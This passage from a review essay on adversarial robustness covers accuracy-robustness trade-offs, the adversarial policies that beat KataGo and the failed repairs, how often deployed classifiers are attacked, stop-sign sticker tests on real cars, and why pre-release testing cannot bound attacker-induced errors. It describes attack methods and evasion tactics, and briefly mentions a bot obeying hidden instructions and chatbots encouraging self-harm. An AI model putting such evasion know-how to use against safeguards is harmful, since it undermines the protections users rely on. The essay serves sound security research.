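| Middle | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| Largest | 88.74% | 66.10% |

Between the smallest and the middle network, ordinary accuracy rose by 0.15 points and accuracy under attack by almost 5.

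From 2018 to 2024, better methods, data and computation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.04% to 73.71%. The current leading model used 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the standard training set. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built it, fitted curves to the effect of scale and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%. They estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some of the permitted changes alter what the picture shows. A perfect score is therefore probably not a sensible target on this benchmark.

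*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su et al., 2018) tested 18 ImageNet models trained in the ordinary way and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. The change needed to fool a model shrank in step with the logarithm of its error rate. The design of the network mattered more than its size, although deeper versions of a similar design were slightly more resistant.

Higher accuracy can therefore accompany more or less resistance to attack, depending on how developers trained the models. A bank that knows the accuracy of a supplier's model but not its training method cannot tell which relationship applies.

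### What resistance costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on untouched images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with conventional ones. Where a published figure existed for the same network design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. In a CIFAR-10 test with a weaker attacker, who had a limit on the total change to the image, the loss was 4.0 points.

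These comparisons are rough because the conventional figures come from papers that used different training methods. About a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 at the eight-step limit also had extra training data, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

The gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and conventional ImageNet models has been shrinking. In 2019, robust models averaged 62.56% on unaltered images, 25 points behind the best conventional model of the time. By 2024 they averaged 77.35%, and the gap was under 14 points even though conventional models had also improved.

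The choice of comparison matters a great deal to an operator. The earlier threshold, at which a robust model pays off once 1.5% of inputs are attacks, came from a comparison with RobustBench's own conventional model. An operator could instead buy the best conventional model, at 99.50%. The loss is then 5.82 points, and at equal costs the threshold becomes

$$p^*=\frac{5.82}{5.82+73.71}\approx7.3\%$$

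if the conventional model resists no attacks at all. The same sum for ImageNet gives about 16%. This is better support for leaving the model alone than the 1.5% figure suggested.

Developers can avoid part of the loss in ordinary accuracy that comes with making a model robust. Two RobustBench entries mix the outputs of a conventional network and a robust one. Their accuracy on untouched images is 95.19% and 95.23%, above that of the leaderboard's own conventional model, and their accuracy under attack is 69.71% and 68.06%.

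*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported a smaller loss of ordinary accuracy in a network that interprets error signals from a quantum computer. Adversarial training cut an automated attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 94.5%. When the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired network, successful attacks at the old weak point fell by 96%, but the attacker found and used a different one.

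### Predictive but fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains the loss with a simple mathematical case. A model has to decide whether a label is +1 or −1 using two kinds of evidence: one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features. Each equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

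1. A single weak feature points to the right label about 51.2% of the time, so it is nearly useless by itself.
2. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise by a factor of 100, to 0.01. The average now sits three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a model that uses it is right 99.87% of the time.
3. An attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. That is tiny next to the noise in any one feature, but it moves the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The model is now right 0.13% of the time.
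4. A shift of 0.06 cannot flip the strong feature, whose value is either +1 or −1. A model that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

The most accurate model in this example is almost defenceless, and the robust one gives up nearly five points. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer model escapes the problem. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a model's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, then

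$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If the strong feature is right on 95% of ordinary inputs ($p$ = 95%), a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The model can get the remaining 5% right only by relying on the weak features over the strong one. The attacker creates the same conflict between features on the other 95%, where relying on the weak features gives the wrong answer.

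Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on anything the attacker can flip, so the model discards evidence that would have helped on ordinary inputs. The proof requires the strong feature to be wrong sometimes. If it were always right, a model could use it alone and lose no accuracy. Real photographs may be closer to that case, since people recognise most of them easily even after small pixel changes. The narrowing gap on ImageNet also suggests that some of the loss comes from the difficulty of learning the strong features rather than from a fixed limit.

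Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real image models use fragile evidence of this kind. They altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that a conventional network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the photograph with that class. To a person, the new labels were wrong, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats. A new network trained on this set classified 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

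The network could only have learned this from the faint alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. In a stricter version, the researchers altered the pictures in each class towards the next class on the list. A network that learned from the visible animal would then have given wrong answers on the test, but the network trained on these pictures still got 44% right.

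This account fits the view that attacks exploit what a model learned in ordinary training, without any separate mechanism. But the fragile patterns improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, so developers who select for accuracy may also be selecting for fragility. The account also offers a reason why attacks transfer between models, since separately trained models can learn the same patterns.

### Accuracy in noise and fog

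A fair test of Ford and colleagues' view compares resistance to attack with corruption robustness. Croce and colleagues ran a small comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog:

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.0% | 74.4% |
| Adversarially trained, first | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained, second | 53.42% | 22.0% |
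| Adversarially trained, third | 59.53% | 31.1% |

In fog, the model with no resistance to attack did about twice as well as the best of the three robust models, and among those three, the one that was easiest to attack did best. As in Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training helped on average across all types of disturbance. The link is therefore reasonable for noise, which spreads small changes over every pixel much as these attacks do, but it does not hold for fog.

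A model's resistance also depends on the kind of attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Judged only by their worst results, the models did worse than random guessing.

### A Go program that lost to a bad player

Image models still make many ordinary mistakes, so their vulnerability to attack might fade as they improve. The board game Go provides a way to test this. Two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any human. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but only with a head start of two stones. International Business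 Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin said before the match that beating such a program in an even game was currently impossible.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They chose Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Every opponent in Go is already trying to win, so a program's average strength should be a good guide to its worst-case performance.

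Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. The attacking program instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not see the network's parameters or make illegal moves.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without any look-ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo examining 4,096 possible continuations before each move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million continuations per move, which takes over an hour on good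 home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacking program plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The researcher also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, while the world's best player needed a head start of two stones to win by normal means.

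Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. As in the sphere experiment, ordinary inputs had apparently not revealed the errors.

Two other Go programs that play better than humans shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should not win any games against programs this strong.

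### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original type of network caused the weakness. The table shows how often an attacker won after training against each program. The December 2023 results come from *Beyond the Board*,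 an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

| Program | Continuations examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

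The repairs made attacks harder, but none of them stopped every attacker. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round program, won 81% of games against it when the program examined 512 continuations, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer stressed that two attacks with new names exploited the same ring weakness. Beginners can learn to defend against all of these variations, whereas KataGo learned each one almost separately. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 continuations.

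A trade-off with accuracy does not easily explain these failures. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go lacks the built-in conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described, since a perfect player would play perfectly against every opponent. They suspect that the cause is the training method, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose moves as it does. KataGo misjudges rings no matter who builds them, which fits the view that attackers find ordinary faults, although its strength in normal games did not reveal this one.

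There is little evidence on current versions. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, quotes the former world champion Ke Jie as saying on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing senseless moves. He may have been describing the earlier findings.

### A measurement that would settle the question

The evidence better supports measuring resistance to attack separately. Ordinary accuracy does not predict resistance unless one also knows how the developers trained the model, and KataGo shows that even a system that far outperforms humans can be vulnerable. The evidence is less decisive against Ford and colleagues, who never relied on accuracy on unaltered inputs. A model's error rate on noisy inputs might still predict its resistance to small pixel changes well enough to be useful.

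To find out, researchers would need a large set of current models with different training methods, most of them conventional, since companies mainly deploy those. RobustBench has only one conventionally trained model in its CIFAR-10 table. The researchers would measure each model's error rate on untouched inputs, under many kinds of disturbance, and under an attack adapted to that model, with the same limits and computing budget for all. They would then use half the models to develop a formula that predicts the error rate under attack from the other two rates, and test it on the other half. If the predictions were within a few percentage points for models trained by methods not represented in the first half, an operator could skip the attack test. A formula based on ordinary accuracy alone would already fail, because it would give nearly the same prediction for the CIFAR-10 models that scored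 73.71% and 0.26% under attack.

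## How often deployed systems are attacked and whether the attack gets through

A model that is easy to fool in a laboratory can cause little trouble in use if few people try to fool it or if other parts of the product catch its mistakes. Both factors affect the break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues, which uses the share of inputs that are attacks and the cost of each successful attack. There is little public evidence about attacks on most kinds of deployed classifier. Phishing detection is the main exception, because criminals attack it every day and security companies keep the pages they find.

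### Phishing pages in a working detector

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website so that visitors will type in their passwords or card numbers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked whether people who make such pages use the methods in research papers. Most of those methods rely on a gradient, a calculation of how each small change to an input would raise or lower the model's score. Several people from industry had told a research seminar in 2022 that "real attackers guess".

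The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector uses deep learning, meaning large neural networks. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort.

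Apruzzese and colleagues examined these phishing pages by hand. The vast majority differed from anything in the detector's training data. They looked more closely at a small part of the rest, and the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* offers screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The tricks they found had been known for decades and still worked on a modern commercial system. On whether real attackers compute gradients, however, they concluded only that "we cannot prove it (yet)". A simple trick is good evidence that the attacker guessed, but it does not rule out a calculation, because the finished page does not show how it was designed.

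*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), a later study that included a manual analysis of 6,000 detection failures, supports the same conclusion. Some detectors recognise the imitated brand by its logo, and a phisher could evade them by leaving the logo out.

The figure of 9,000 is not a count of successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the earlier study, describes how one such detector sorts pages. The detector compares each page with the genuine websites of known brands. It blocks a page that closely resembles a brand's site without being one, and it passes a page that resembles none of them. Pages in between go into a queue for a security analyst, because blocking them at once might cut off a legitimate site.

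With this design, a count of the queue leaves out the most successful phishing pages, which the detector passed with high confidence. It also includes pages whose makers may never have thought about the detector. Suppose a criminal copies the website of a small regional bank that is new to the detector. The criminal made the page to deceive the bank's customers, so the detector's mistake is an accidental error on a hostile input. The same mistake would be an induced error if the criminal had blurred the bank's logo to evade the detector. Both pages do the same harm, and an analyst may be unable to tell which one was designed to evade detection.

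### Eight reported attacks

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight attacks that other authors had presented as real or practical. They took most of them from a list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and asked of each one whether a real attacker would have had a reason to do it. They had six possible reservations:

1. The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.
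3. The defender could have largely prevented it with existing tools outside machine learning.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting.
5. Academics simulated a real attack, or tested a real product, without malice.
6. A third party found the weakness and told the company, which fixed it.

| Reported attack | Reservations |
|---|---|
| Text typical of harmless software gets malware past Cylance's antivirus product | 6 |
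| Researchers copy a machine-translation service by querying it | 2, 4, 5 |
| A face-recognition company leaves its code and training data exposed online | 6 |
| A printed patch on a hat hides the wearer from face recognition | 1, 2, 4 |
| Researchers copy Proofpoint's spam filter and find emails that fool the original | 2, 6 |
| Criminals defeat face recognition at a Chinese tax office | 3 |
| Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results, which Microsoft denies | None |
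| A recorded sound makes a voice-recognition system accept the wrong speaker | 2, 3, 4 |

Five of the eight cases (antivirus, hat, spam, tax and voice) involve inputs meant to make a classifier err. Of these, only the tax case was a crime. The attackers stole photographs of other people and used computer-generated moving images, or deepfakes, to imitate a live person in front of the camera. They sent invoices under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million. The case shows that induced errors can be very expensive, though Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the loss.

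The review is better evidence about famous examples than about how often attacks occur. Raff and colleagues left out cases with no second source and any case in which people had worked by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages. But Apruzzese and colleagues believe that real attackers do work by hand. The review would therefore have left out a forger who adjusts a licence by eye until the bank accepts it.

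### What the incident databases contain

*What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (Tuovinen and Halunen, 2024) reports a November 2023 search of six public databases, two of which cover cyberattacks in general. Tuovinen and Halunen looked for incidents that met four conditions: the event was confirmed, it was deliberate, it exploited a weakness in the AI part of a system, and it caused demonstrable harm. Six incidents met all four. Another 27 met three fully and the fourth in part, and most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Eight more lacked the details needed to decide.

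Three of the six were attacks on a deployed classifier through its inputs. People made small changes to posts with false claims about COVID-19 so that Facebook's filter would miss them. Others coordinated to upload many versions of a video of a suicide and got it past TikTok's filter. The third was the Chinese tax fraud. The remaining three were a Twitter bot that followed instructions hidden in users' messages, the corruption of Tay, and malicious code in a package used by the machine-learning library PyTorch. The PyTorch case looks like an ordinary software attack, and it is hard to see how it met the condition about the AI component.

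Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for adversarial examples in the narrow sense or signs of gradient calculations, and found neither. Part of the difference comes from definitions. A slightly reworded post about COVID-19 meets neither of their criteria, but it fits the broad definition of an adversarial input.

Each database entry also covers a story, which can include any number of attacks. The Facebook entry is a single incident, although users must have evaded the filter with a great many posts. When Tuovinen and Halunen wrote, the AI Incident Database had collected about 650 incidents of every kind since it began, while the phishing detector gave uncertain results for nearly 14 times as many samples in one month.

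Other collections are no larger. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from failures to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. The public reports often omitted facts about the company and its use of AI, so the researchers could not properly investigate the attackers' motives.

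The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue behind most of Raff and colleagues' cases, lists attack techniques and grades each one as feasible, demonstrated or realized. "Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in a real attack. Collecting public models and data to prepare an attack is graded "realized", for example, while searching the research literature for ideas is graded "demonstrated". The grades help a company decide which techniques to take seriously, but they do not show how often each one is used, since one confirmed use is enough for the top grade. The catalogue also covers chatbots and AI agents, so its total size is a poor guide to attacks on classifiers.

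### What practitioners have seen

Companies do not publish most attacks on their systems, so another approach is to survey their staff anonymously. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four (17.3%) said someone had got around one of their AI systems, and eight of those had seen it happen more than four times.

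The researchers then read the 24 respondents' descriptions. Four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Six described data breaches, and nine were blank or too vague to classify. Only five described attacks on machine learning, two involving training data and three involving inputs. One of the three respondents who described input attacks wrote that job applicants were submitting many applications to learn what a recruitment system rewarded. The other two reported recognition errors in self-driving vehicles that led to dangerous route planning, and both doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

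The survey of 139 respondents therefore contains one clear case of people deliberately inducing errors in a working system. Later in the questionnaire, a participant described a further case, in which users tried different comments to find what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared the results with others. This is the same kind of patient guessing as in the phishing study. No respondent described an attack whose inputs clearly had to be calculated using the model.

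These numbers cannot be used to estimate an attack rate for industry as a whole. The researchers recruited volunteers, largely through personal contacts and online groups, and many of them worked at companies that had not yet deployed a model. Respondents who knew more about attacks on machine learning were also more worried about them, so some who knew less may have seen an attack without recognising it.

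Reports may be so few partly because outsiders cannot access many models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, in which nearly half said that outsiders could not query their model at all. The table compares the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number that published query-only attacks needed.

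| Queries open to an outsider | Share of practitioners | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that only 4.8% of the practitioners reported. But a low limit protects less than the table suggests, because a guesser needs no published method. Against Goodfellow's image classifier, with its 2% error rate, someone who submits 99 ordinary images has a chance of

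$$1-0.98^{99}\approx 86\%$$

of finding at least one mistake. At the 0.1% error rate of the bank's document checker, the chance falls to about 9%. A tight limit is therefore much more useful on an accurate model, as long as the attacker cannot open another account and start again.

### Why the counts are unreliable in both directions

A successful attack usually looks like an ordinary mistake. The two respondents with the self-driving vehicles knew that something had gone wrong but could not say whether anyone was responsible. A bank that discovers a forged licence after the borrower has vanished may record the loss as a bad loan. Even if it records a fraud, it may not know whether the forger had studied the model or was lucky.

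Many organisations have been unable to tell how often their systems are attacked or whether the attacks succeed. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. Raff and colleagues note that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to making models robust. The interviews are now old, but many of the recorded incidents date from the same years.

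The effect of several such obstacles multiplies. Suppose a company notices one induced error in ten, correctly identifies one in ten of those as deliberate, and tells the public about one in a hundred of the cases it identifies. The public then learns of

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.01=0.0001$$

or one in every 10,000. These proportions are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones, and a public count of three is compatible with anything from a handful of attacks to tens of thousands.

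Demonstrations by researchers raise the counts. Tuovinen and Halunen counted 6 full matches. Including partial matches would have raised the total to 33, and most of the increase would have come from demonstrations. These are far more likely than criminal attacks to reach a database because researchers, unlike criminals, want to publish.

Changes in incident counts over time are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. If a database lists 10 incidents in one year and 20 in the next, while use has tripled and reporting has not changed, the rate of harm per use has fallen by a third. Hoffmann reports in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that incidents have surged with wider use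 of AI. That surge covers every kind of harm, so it does not by itself show whether attackers have become more active.

Mengesha and colleagues also show that entries in the AI Incident Database vary widely in how much they cover. They searched it for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were general accounts that might together represent anything from about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. Counts of attacks on classifiers have the same problem, because a researcher's test and a report about thousands of people each count as one entry. Databases drawn from the news also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, so a bank's steady losses to forged documents are less likely to appear.

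Attacks are routine where attackers gain from each success and lose nothing by failing, as with phishing, spam and banned posts. There is little sign of them in medical imaging, where Raff and colleagues note that altering the patient's record would be much easier than altering the scan. The average share of hostile inputs across all deployed classifiers would therefore be of no use to either kind of operator. A bank needs the share in its own traffic, and a figure from a hospital or a spam filter would badly mislead it.

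### Stickers on stop signs

An attack may make the model fail without making the whole product fail. The traffic-sign study by Wang and colleagues is the most direct test of this because it used working cars. Stickers failed in 28 of 30 combinations, but the details are less reassuring than the attack's low overall success rate suggests.

The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits. For each of these five pairs of car and sign, the researchers tried three published attacks, each designed on two publicly available models because they had no access to the cars' own software. They drove towards each sign at 5 mph across the roof of a car park in bright sunshine and repeated every test three times.

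Both successful attacks used stickers on stop signs, and both worked every time against the same car. In the papers that introduced them, these attacks had succeeded only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time when transferred between academic models. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, so a manufacturer who ranked the attacks by danger using the published results would have put them in the wrong order.

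Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs explains part of the low success rate. To test for this memory, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars remembered the sign every time. When the researchers included this memory in their calculations, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even if the attacker knew everything about the model.

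Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because no sticker fooled the one car without a memory for signs, and the car that two stickers fooled had one. Differences between the academic models and the cars' own software may matter at least as much. Three runs are also very few, since a sticker that worked half the time would still fail all three in one test out of eight.

The researchers tested only attacks that hide a real sign from the car, but attacks that make it detect a fake sign may be more dangerous. The car's memory helps these attacks. By the researchers' analysis, their success rate can be more than 90 percentage points higher than that of attacks that hide a sign, so a manufacturer should not take the low figure for hidden signs as evidence that fake signs would also usually fail.

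### Other parts that an attacker has to get past

Large online services surround their classifiers with other defenses. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many test messages. Deep learning works best in the last layer, which few messages reach. A spammer has to get through every layer, and because the verdict takes time and draws on several of them, the spammer cannot easily tell which change to a message affected it.

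In the Proofpoint case, the attack defeated only one part of the detection system. Researchers built a copy of the company's model with the help of information that the product wrote into emails, then used the copy to find messages that fooled the original. Raff and colleagues still rate the risk as low because the other parts of the system kept working.

Attacks on image classifiers also work less well on commercial cloud services than recent papers have claimed, according to tests in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025). Those papers reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu et al. blame several common mistakes in how researchers test these attacks, often against a model on their own computer.

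Some of this protection disappears once an attacker learns how the system works. Many products crop or shrink an image before the model sees it, which removes some of the attacker's changes. Sitawarin et al. (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter!*, found that an attacker who doesn't know about this step wastes many queries. They also showed that an attacker can work out what the step does with a few hundred queries, and that attacks then succeed as well as they would on the model alone. An operator who limits each outsider to 50 queries therefore keeps most of the protection, but it probably won't last if queries are unlimited.

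### When a person is the last check

A phishing page that gets past a detector must still deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past the stricter threshold of a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled nearly everyone, including people with computing expertise, but most participants easily recognised others as fakes. The researchers judged most of the hundreds of pages supplied by the company behind the detector to be poorly made.

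An operator who counts every missed page equally will therefore spend effort on pages that would have fooled hardly anyone. Draganovic and colleagues recommend starting with pages that deceive both the detector and people. The number of such pages is also a more useful measure than the detector's error rate alone. If a detector misses 100 phishing pages and 80 of them are obvious to visitors, fixing it for the other 20 removes most of the harm.

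People can catch attacks that have passed every automatic check. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examined messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed the companies' security systems. The sample shows that such messages reach ordinary staff and that staff recognise some of them. It cannot show what proportion they recognise, because messages that deceived their recipients were not reported and so were not in the study.

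A human check works only when the person can see something the model did not. A visitor to a phishing page can notice an odd web address or an unexpected request, but a bank clerk who looks at the same flawless picture of a licence that the model accepted is unlikely to notice anything the model missed.

### The cost of an attack in 2026

Researchers usually judge how difficult an attack is by counting its queries. Apruzzese and colleagues object that this leaves out human effort, which they consider significant. They examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm. A criminal who can make queries for free would prefer to finish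 sooner, as the third-place team did.

A rough formula for the cost of an attack is

$$C = hw + qc$$

where $h$ is the number of hours of skilled work, $w$ is the hourly wage, $q$ is the number of queries and $c$ is the cost of each query. Suppose a forger needs 20 hours at $50 an hour and 320 queries at one cent each. The total is $1,003.20, almost all of it labour. If an AI tool that costs $20 to run reduces the work to one hour, the total falls to $73.20. A forger who expects to gain $500 would have given up before and will now go ahead.

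Suppose the bank also demands a new verified account after every ten queries, and each account costs the forger $25. The 320 queries then require 32 accounts, which cost $800. With the AI tool, the attack costs $873.20 in total, and the forger who expects $500 gives up again. These prices are invented, but they illustrate which defences cheap AI weakens. Attackers who use AI need less skill and patience, so a model is no longer protected by being tedious to attack. Charges for access, identity checks and limits on attempts still work, provided that AI does not also make false identities cheap. The tax fraud, in which deepfakes stood in for living people, is a reason to doubt that all of these defences will keep working.

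Most of the evidence on AI and attackers in 2026 concerns software in general. In a July draft, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) writes that AI models are very effective at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that the situation currently favours attackers. This does not show that classifiers have become easier to fool. Finding a flaw in a program is a different task from finding an error in a model, and break-ins could increase without any change in the number of induced errors.

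Someone who breaks into a company's servers can copy its model and practise attacking it in private, with full knowledge of the model and no limit on queries. Raff and colleagues treat this kind of attack as impractical in most cases because it requires an earlier break-in. Their estimate therefore becomes less reliable as break-ins become easier, even if many intruders would still prefer to do more direct damage.

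## Whether testing before release can bound the risk

Before release, a bank can test its document checker on documents for which its staff already know the correct answers. This test puts a numerical limit on the risk of accidental errors, even if nobody understands how the model works. The limit does not cover errors that an attacker induces, and every method that could replace it depends on an assumption about what the attacker will do.

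### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose the bank draws 3,000 documents at random from recent submissions and the checker gets all of them right. If its true error rate is $r$, it has a chance of $1-r$ of getting any one document right, and a chance of $(1-r)^n$ of getting $n$ independent documents right. The bank looks for the highest $r$ at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

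$$(1-r)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n=3{,}000$, $r$ is about 0.1%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the checker is wrong on at most about one in 1,000 ordinary documents. The bank would have to test about 3 million documents to get a limit of one in a million.

The calculation multiplies $1-r$ by itself because it treats every document as an independent draw from the same process. This is roughly true of documents from next month's honest customers, but a forger sends a document because the checker accepts it, so the 0.1% limit does not apply to the forger's documents.

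Testing on last year's forgeries helps only against forgers who have not changed their methods, and the sample leaves out any forgery good enough to go undetected.

Random testing can miss rare failures even when the sample is very large. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so the system will almost always look the same as one that never fails. They recommend attacking the system deliberately even if its owner expects no attackers, because a determined search that finds nothing is strong evidence against rare accidents too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that testing before release cannot by itself bound the failures that an attacker induces afterwards.

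### Why attack-based tests flatter the model

A tester can attack the model before release and count how often it fails, but the count includes only the errors that the attack finds. The earlier model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly. Suppose that for 700 of those 950, some permitted change to the image would make the model mislabel it. If a weak attack finds such a change for only 300 images, the tester reports a robust accuracy of 65%, when the true figure is 25%.

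Ordinary tests do not have this bias. A random sample can make a model look better or worse than it is, and a larger sample reduces both errors. Uesato and colleagues point out that an attack-based test understates the risk on average, and they call the gap between the true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. In the example, the obscurity is 40 percentage points. Running the same weak attack on 10,000 images would still give the wrong figure, about 65%, with a smaller margin of error.

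The way testers combine attacks can add to the bias. Suppose one attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 images and a second fools it on a different 400. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but an attacker can use whichever works on each image, so the correct figure is 20%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails.

Reported robust accuracy can also be too low if the tester breaks the rules of the threat model, for instance by changing pixels more than it allows. Carlini and colleagues say that such a result may be useful but does not refute the defence. If the attack stays within the rules, the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy for the tested images.

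### Defences that fell to stronger attacks

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues attacked five published defences again under standardised conditions. The attacks could change each pixel value only up to set limits, measured on the scale from 0 to 255.

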